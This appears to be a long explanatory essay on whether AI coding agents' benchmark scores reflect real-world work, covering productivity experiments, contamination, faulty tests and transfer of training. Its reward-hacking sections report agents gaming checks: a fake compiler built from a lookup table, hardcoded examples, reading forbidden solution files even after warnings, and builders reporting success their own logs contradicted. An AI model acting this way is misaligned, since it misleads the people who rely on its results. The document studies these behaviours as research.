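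The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest of the eight, solved 16.2%. Each model attempted only ten tasks, eight times each, which shows how dependable an agent is on those tasks but little about how it would do on others. A single task is worth ten percentage points, as much as the gap between first and fourth place, so a slightly different choice of tasks could reorder the top of the list. It is safer to conclude that all eight combinations failed more than half the time on work of a kind that companies pay for.

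Company software is also often spread over several repositories that depend on one another, while each SWE-bench task stays within one. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) collects 171 real changes that require edits to more than one repository. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of them on the first attempt. The most common failure, at 44.2%, was a mismatch between repositories, for example when one program sends data in a new format but another still handles only the old one. The edits in each repository can look correct when reviewed separately.

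The pattern extends beyond programming to office work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests agents on work such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Its 91 tasks come from four projects that would each take several weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Strict scoring lowers this figure too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on 31 of the 91 tasks no model scored above 50% even with partial credit.

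Models have improved since then. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In all of these tests, the agent works without human help. A developer working with the agent can answer a question in seconds or throw away a bad patch, so its failures may slow the work very little. Researchers can test this by measuring how long people take with and without AI.

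METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. This separated the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because developers choosing for themselves would have used AI where it suited the task. Economists had predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%, according to the abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Instead, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range from about 2% to 40%.

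The developers believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them. METR examined 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown, including the size of the projects, their quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools, and concluded that the design of the experiment was probably not the main cause. Even so, the result applies to developers who had little to learn from an assistant about their own code, and to tools that are now far out of date.

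METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Returning developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. But METR's plausible ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rightly rejects treating the 18% figure as a measured productivity gain, as some people have done.

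The larger problem is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose AI saves a developer 18 hours on each of three tasks and makes no difference to seven others. If the developer withholds those three, the measured benefit is zero.

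*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. They could apparently tell to some extent where it would help, so the tasks they held back because they expected a large speedup would probably have shown a larger benefit than the rest.

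Even the time spent on a task has become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour may finish three tasks that each took an hour by the clock. METR thinks AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but its data can't show by how much.

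### When a better model disappeared for 19 days

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, November 2026) examines whether a higher-scoring model gets more work done. On 12 June, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and access returned on 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua treated the interruption as a natural experiment because the developers hadn't chosen when to lose the model.

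Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The comparison removes changes that affected everyone. For example, if the share of pull requests that were merged fell by 3 points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by 2 points among the others, Hua would attribute only 1 point to the loss of the model.

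Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (range −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that when developers switched to newer Claude models on five other occasions in 2026, their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (range −1.9 to +0.2). In a set of six upgrades where the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (range −4.9% to +10.2%).

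Hua's data show that the merge rate is a poor measure of the quality of the work. About 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already being merged before the model came out, so there was little room for improvement. If the true effect were 4.3 points, the top of Hua's range, Fable 5 would have led to the merging of more than half of the pull requests that would otherwise have failed. Developers also usually judged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. These merges are therefore very different from the decisions of METR's maintainers, who were reviewing other people's patches.

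The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling, so it is the more informative result. It suggests that a better model did not bring a large, immediate jump in output among people who already had a capable one. But a spelling correction counts the same as a new feature, and developers may give a stronger model harder work. Hua's title is therefore too strong. The study found no sign of more merged pull requests, but it can't show whether the changes in them were larger, better or more difficult.

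### Who does the remaining work

Companies that use AI agents heavily still rely on people to guide the agents. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Cognition, drawing on its experience with Devin, says that people have to step in because models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated limits and foreseeing the later effects of a change.

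The 88% is a share of changes, so a developer who types "use the existing function" counts the same as one who rewrites half the patch. *SWE-Together* (2026) tries to measure the difference. It turns recorded sessions between developers and agents into repeatable tasks, with a simulated user who has the original developer's aims and steps in when the agent goes wrong. It then scores the finished code and, separately, how much correction the agent needed. Two agents that produce equally good code can get very different results on the second measure, which matters to someone who has to supervise one all day.

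Feedback can close much of the gap in the finished product, since a reviewer can in principle keep asking for changes until the patch is good enough. Whether this saves time depends on how long the review takes and how much the reviewer has to repair. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to make a change by hand, while instructing an agent and reviewing its patch takes 20 minutes, and half of the patches need repairs.

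| Situation | Instructions and review | Average repair time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs take 26 minutes | 20 min | 13 min | 33 min |
| Repairs mean starting over | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min |
| Repairs mean starting over, and review is slow | 40 min | 30 min | 70 min |

In the first row, a repair takes as long as METR's staff estimated in 2025 for patches that had passed the tests, and the developer saves nearly half an hour. In the last row, the agent makes the developer slower, even though it produces an acceptable patch in half of cases. A large change with an unreliable handover note belongs in the last row, because the reviewer has to check everything the agent has marked as done.

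The person who saves time by using an agent may also not be the one who has to review its work. Someone who sends an agent's patch to an open-source project might spend 5 minutes on it instead of an hour, while the maintainer spends 30 minutes finding out that it doesn't fix the bug. Contributors can take on some of that work by running the tests and reading the patch before they send it. They are often better placed to do this than the maintainer because they know what they asked the agent for.

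Pull requests in Hua's sample seldom had a reviewer, so the extra work rarely fell to one. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened, with no approval from anyone but its author. Any fault the author missed is now in the project, and whoever next changes that code will have to deal with it.

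## How a score can rise without the skill

An agent that scores well on tests but does poorly in practice may be good at small repairs and weaker at the rest of the job. It may also have passed some tests without much skill even at small repairs. The model may have seen the answer during training, a faulty test may have accepted a bad patch, or the agent may have written code that does little beyond passing the tests.

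### Leaked answers

AI companies train their models on much the same public code that SWE-bench draws on, so a model's training data may already include the bug report, the gold patch and the release notes. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because companies gather training text in bulk.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs that a model has memorized test material. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) did this by withholding information that a model would need to work out the answer. In one test, they gave models only a project's name and a bug report and asked which file needed changing. On reports that didn't mention the file, OpenAI's o3 was right 70% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 63% for a sample from the rest of SWE-bench. It was right 50% of the time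 for mostly newer issues from the same projects and 47% for issues from seven other popular Python projects.

Someone who knows Django well can often guess the file too, so the 70% is weak evidence by itself. The drop to 50% on newer issues from the same projects is more suspicious, since general knowledge of a project should help with old and new issues alike. However, the newer issues might just be harder to match to a file.

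In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked the models to rewrite them. They counted how many runs of five consecutive tokens (short pieces of text) matched the real code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 18.2% on the newer issues. They also showed models the code just before a fix and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini had the lowest rate, at 11.7%. This second test is weaker evidence of memory, because a changed passage can be a single obvious line and the test had no unseen tasks for comparison.

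OpenAI found more direct evidence of leaked answers before it dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django bug report and its fix from little more than the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so the examples show that all three companies' models were affected but not to what extent. The Decoder suggests a possible strategic motive for calling the benchmark contaminated, since leaked answers can make a company's rivals look better, although OpenAI's own model was among the three.

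### How much the memory is worth

A model that remembers a repair might have been able to work it out anyway. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much familiarity adds to a score by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The bug remained, and the researchers used the same tests to check whether the agent had fixed it.

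| Model | Score on original projects | Score on disguised projects | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2.

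Names also carry useful information, so the disguise might have made the tasks harder for anyone. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 issues reported after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the check is small. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer issues, and chance could hide a drop of that size.

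The lost points also don't all come from leaked answers. An engineer who has worked on Django for years finds the right file quickly too, and a company that uses Django would value that familiarity. The loss matters most to a company that wants an agent for private code, where the agent lacks it.

The models kept most of each score on the disguised projects, which suggests that they have real skill at these repairs. They may also have still relied partly on memory. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps on the disguised project instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch. It may have worked out the repair from scratch or taken longer to recognise a familiar problem.

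New tasks avoid most of this uncertainty. The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned. Epoch AI notes that agents attempt them without internet access. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. It could hardly have learned those answers in training, so a model that scores well on a leaked benchmark can also have real ability. Private code like that in Real-SWE gives similar protection, but outsiders can't check the tasks. Neither method prevents a company from training on many similar tasks, which involves no leak but raises the separate question of whether the skill transfers to other work.

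### Tests that give the wrong verdict

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests reject correct fixes. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and was ignoring the type hints in the code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the tool but gives its function another name fails. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

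OpenAI looked at 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. OpenAI chose tasks on which o3 had struggled, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. An agent that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score about 84%, and the best published result was already 80.9%.

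Leaked answers can help a model pass a faulty test. One Django task requires a setting called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't explicitly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, which revealed what the hidden tests would require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On tasks like these, a model may score higher only because it remembers more of the answers.

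In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined these tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

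Some of the benchmark's tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass and raise the score. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review chose it for 4.1%. Other faults can lower scores, as when tests require details that the instructions leave out, or when instructions omit requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour.

Faulty tests can raise or lower scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its tests wrongly reject a quarter of correct patches and wrongly accept a tenth of incorrect ones.

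| Agent | Correct patches | Correct patches that pass | Incorrect patches that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 60 | 2 | 62% |
| Middling | 40 | 30 | 6 | 36% |
| Weak | 20 | 15 | 8 | 23% |

The strong agent's score is 18 points too low and the weak agent's is 3 points too high, so the gap between them is 39 points instead of 60. The ranking could also change if the middling agent remembered the hidden requirements and passed tests that the strong agent fails.

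The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that models passed some tasks without the skill being tested. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the rest could account for only about 70 points of a model's score. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed roughly a third or more of the broken tasks. It may have passed some because the tests were lenient, and others through good guesses or leaked answers. OpenAI's checks found some leakage on SWE-bench Pro, but less than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

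Datacurve had already criticised the benchmark's grading in May. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found wrong verdicts in about a third of the runs it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark at the time, but OpenAI's later findings make the criticism more credible.

Careful audits can remove many of these faults, and AI has made them cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent inspects each task for missing instructions, hidden dependencies and weak grading. But SWE-bench Verified still had faults after an audit by 93 developers. OpenAI says this is because a project's developers write tests to check one particular change, and such tests make poor general standards. It now favours benchmarks with tasks written for the purpose by experienced developers. DeepSWE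 takes this approach, and its tests check what the program does rather than how the agent built it.

### Code written for the checker

Even good tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet, and an agent can learn to handle those and neglect the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for improving a measured result by exploiting gaps in the measurement instead of doing what was intended. The "reward" is the score a model learns to raise during training, often by passing tests. The term covers both deliberate tricks and code that fits the visible examples too closely.

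*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which checks one feature at a time. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as a user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked individually but shared no information.

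In the most blatant case, an agent built a fake compiler. A real compiler translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to translate the visible test programs, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and had its fake compiler look them up. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded it because it kept only the version that scored best on the visible tests.

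Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and most of the shortfall came from features that didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden results a "reward hacking gap". That term is too broad, because combining features is also harder than building them separately. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but for the compiler it grew by 25, and for several other tasks it barely changed. Apparently, the agents had lacked a reason to make the database's features work together, and on some of the other tasks they lacked the ability. In either case, a developer who saw only the visible results would have thought the program was much better than it was.

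### Agents that build other agents

The same problem appears when a customer gives a few examples instead of a test suite. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents create, extend or tune other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the 20 tasks that involved creating or extending an agent, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases, with feedback on how its work handled them. The finished agent was then tested on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements that were in the instructions but not in the examples.

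In eleven attempts to create an agent, the builder's final score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100. Those agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one had the two examples written into its code. The gap is partly due to the hidden cases covering more of the requirements. The five tuning tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On average, tuning raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one attempt, the builder had its agent look for keywords and follow ready-made instructions for the kinds of job it had already seen. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

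Some of the products had code that looked complete but did little or nothing when it ran. Of 270 runs by newly created agents, 58% failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed these failures. A language model reviewed the source code of every product, and its scores, excluding the weakest builder, averaged 44.2 for products that later scored zero and 45.8 for the others. One tool for writing documentation ran without errors and reported that it had finished, but in every hidden case it left four of the five required kinds of output empty.

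The builders' final reports were not reliable, though they were more accurate than those of the products they built. In nine of 61 reports, the builder claimed success that its own records contradicted. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted in this way, so a customer has more reason to check a claim of success. Of 33 products that builders had made by extending an existing agent, 13 reported results that their own logs or saved data contradicted. These errors don't require an intention to deceive, since an agent may have misread its own results, as Stripe's agents did.

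Hiding all the examples would not help, because on the PDF task, agents without examples scored zero, while those with two averaged 34.3 and those with four averaged 33.2. The average on the full set of hidden cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 when the builder was told to write more cases of its own and test the whole product. With only three attempts per condition, Wang and colleagues consider this difference within normal variation.

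### How often it happens, and whether newer models do it less

Counting deliberate shortcuts is difficult because someone usually has to read an agent's records and judge what it was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this by leaving the solutions and tests for 89 tasks in a folder that the agent can find, and using software to record whether the agent opens them.

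When given no instruction about shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These figures probably overstate misconduct, because a note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't forbid reading them, and engineers normally read whatever tests they find. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the file and offered to redo the work without it.

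Shortcuts taken after a warning are harder to excuse. When the prompt warned that the task might contain an unintended shortcut and told the agent to avoid it, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of its runs. Agents could also have taken shortcuts that the software didn't record.

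How often a model takes a shortcut depends heavily on what kind of shortcut is available and how clearly the instructions rule it out. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a special case in the code can pass them, the models took the shortcut in 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, they did so in at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files more often than the other three but took the fewest shortcuts on ImpossibleBench.

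This also makes it hard to say whether newer models behave better. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, but none eliminated the gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found a shortcut rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training by trial and error, had the highest rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* gives 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 itself. The comparison suggests that rewarding a model for results can teach it to look for shortcuts, but it covers only one pair of models.

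The evidence suggests that stronger models less often build programs that work only on the visible tests, but whether they take an available shortcut varies by developer and situation. Several capable models from mid-2026 still took shortcuts after a warning. These experiments did not include the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Publishing an audit trail

Readers of a leaderboard usually can't tell how much any of this affects a score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to report:

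- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- what the tests require without saying so
- what checks the publisher made for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the sound tasks, if some are better than others.

Companies already do a little of this. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark but didn't describe what the benchmark contains.

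A model's score on the sound tasks alone could change a buyer's decision. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, and two models each pass 80. The first passes 62 of the 70 sound tasks and 18 of the broken ones, and the second passes 53 and 27. On the sound tasks they score 89% and 76%, so the first is clearly better at the work, and the second's success on broken tasks is worth investigating. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison with the company's audits, because it published the totals but not its finding for each task.

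Publishing a full list of the tests' hidden requirements would create another answer key that future models could be trained on. The publisher could avoid much of this problem by naming the broken tasks and the type of fault without giving the missing details.

An audit of the tasks also can't show what an agent did during a given run. For that, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the agent could see the tests or scoring code, how many runs there were, and what counted as a shortcut. It also recommends closing the loophole and running the agent again. If the score collapses, as it did for the table of stored translations on unfamiliar programs, the agent had not learned to do the task.

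## Whether skill at one test transfers to other work

A model can earn a high score on a sound test, without leaked answers, and still have learned to do only that kind of task. A company that chooses an agent because it fixes bugs well may also want it to plan a feature or finish a half-written function. Transfer is when practice at one task improves a person's or model's performance on another. Researchers call it near transfer when the new task resembles the practised one, and far transfer when it doesn't. Piano lessons that help someone learn the organ are an example of near transfer, and if they also improved that person's arithmetic, that would be far transfer.

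### Practice and coaching in people

People who retake an intelligence test usually do better. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites an analysis by Scharfen and colleagues, in which scores on many kinds of cognitive test rose until the third attempt and then seemed to level off. Taking a test twice is unlikely to make people much more intelligent.

A 2007 paper by te Nijenhuis and colleagues, quoted in *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, divides a test score into a general factor called g, narrower abilities, and skill at the particular test. Almost all of a score's value for predicting other results comes from g. Gains from training were unrelated to g and did not carry over to other tests.

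Practice can therefore raise a score while making it less informative. Suppose an employer uses a puzzle test to choose trainees. One applicant scores 110 without preparation. Another would have scored 100 but reaches 115 after practising similar puzzles for weeks. If the practice improved only puzzle-solving, the employer will choose the weaker applicant.

Training can also improve a real ability without improving others. In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, trained children got better at holding information in mind, but their intelligence test scores did not improve significantly more than those of untrained children. The two groups started with unequal scores, which makes the comparison less reliable.

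Some preparation makes a test fairer. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* distinguishes practice from familiarisation, which only shows people how the test works. Familiarisation reduces anxiety and hardly changes people's scores. But learning how a test works can greatly change a language model's score, as the next experiment shows.

### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

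Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and their colleagues at JetBrains tested transfer within a single project. They chose Django because 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from it. If training for that benchmark improves programming in general, it should at least help with other work on Django.

Shibaev and colleagues took one version of Django and set 359 tasks of each of three kinds:

- Generation: write a missing function from its name, its inputs and a description.
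- Completion: write the second half of a function from the first half, with no description.
- Repair: find and correct the one broken function in a file, given the error messages from Django's tests.

They added 341 short programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The models worked without a harness, so they received the relevant code in the prompt and gave a single answer.

The seven models were open models that other groups had trained further on SWE-bench-style repairs. The table shows each model's gain or loss, in percentage points, compared with the model it was built from. The SWE-bench figures come from the models' developers. "32B" and "7B" mean 32 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

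| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
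| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench. In the 28 comparisons on other tasks, performance fell in 18 and rose in 10, and six of the 10 improvements were in generation.

SWE-agent-LM-32B had the largest gain on SWE-bench, where its score rose from 7.0% to 40.2%, or from 35 tasks to 201. On the Django repair tasks, its score fell from 47.4% to 40.1%, or 26 fewer repairs out of 359. Both tests involve fixing bugs, often in the same project, so one would have expected at least some improvement on the Django tasks.

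Half of the 28 changes are smaller than three points, and since each model had one attempt per task, changes that small mean little. Of the 14 larger changes, 11 are losses. But the size of the losses depends heavily on two models that had trouble formatting their answers.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

A model can write correct code and still fail because the grading program can't read its answer. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use in a harness, although the instructions called for a plain function. On the generation tasks, this made the program unable to read its answers for 113 functions that the original model had got right. The 32B version kept to the requested format.

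Across the three Django tasks, 47.2% of the newly failed answers had formatting errors, such as unreadable output or wrong indentation. The other 52.8% had substantive errors, such as a function that returned the wrong result. Formatting errors matter to anyone who needs the output, but a small program could correct many of them, and they don't show that a model has become worse at programming.

Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes ignored the format. The other five lost an average of 1.6 points on the Django tasks, though they gained an average of 25.6 points on SWE-bench. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the training brought no general improvement than that it did general harm.

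Shibaev and colleagues also ran some of the models in a harness that gave them the file's location but left them to open and edit the file. With a limit of ten steps, the original 32B model solved 8.6% of the generation tasks, compared with 64.1% when it received the code directly. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% under the same limit and 63.5% with 75 steps. So the training did transfer to a new kind of task, as long as the model could work the way it had practised.

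Much of the 33-point gain on SWE-bench may therefore come from learning to use the harness. That skill is useful for a coding agent, but a company that wanted a model to complete code as its developers type would have gained nothing from it. If the company had relied on the SWE-bench score, it would have chosen the wrong model.

Shibaev and colleagues then trained two of the original models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, but scores on the other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. After training on completion, the 32B model scored 74.7% on that task, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 76.6%. On repair it scored 24.5%, half its score before the training, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.3%.

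### From mathematics to other subjects

Companies train models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other subjects.

The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training made solutions with correct answers more likely.

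| Test | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming puzzles | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but only imitation made it worse at programming and at following instructions. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained by imitation tended to add words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working of a mathematics problem.

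Some of the largest gains may come from learning how to answer. The original model scored so low on planning (10.7%) that it may have had trouble giving answers in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training, partly because the model had learned the required answer format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, which is better evidence of transfer.

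The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the explanation, attributing the transfer to "on-policy" training. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own attempts, whether by reinforcement learning or by a supervised method. Training a model to copy another model's solutions pushes it towards wording and habits it would not otherwise produce, which can disrupt what it already does well. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also found transfer when a stronger model guided a weaker one's own attempts. Training on programming or science questions generally improved the weaker model's performance in mathematics.

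### How firm the result is

Skills learned by imitation can transfer too, if the training lasts long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the earlier finding by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions, once each. The model improved at mathematics, but most of its other skills gained little or got worse. When they trained it on the same solutions eight times, its scores on several other tests fell, recovered, and ended higher than they started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

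The solutions came from another model, so this result contradicts the idea that transfer requires a model to learn from its own attempts. But the result depended on good solutions and a capable model. Lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models copied the length of the solutions without the useful habits, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. The successful training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

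Gains from reinforcement learning transfer less dependably than the original experiment suggested. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. A study of a single model therefore can't establish that gains from a training method transfer to other work.

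Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the Qwen model before training with 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming puzzle, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used the same one in all 16 answers. This narrowing helps if the strategy the model now uses most suits the new task, and hurts if the task needs one the model has nearly stopped using.

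### Which tasks are near each other

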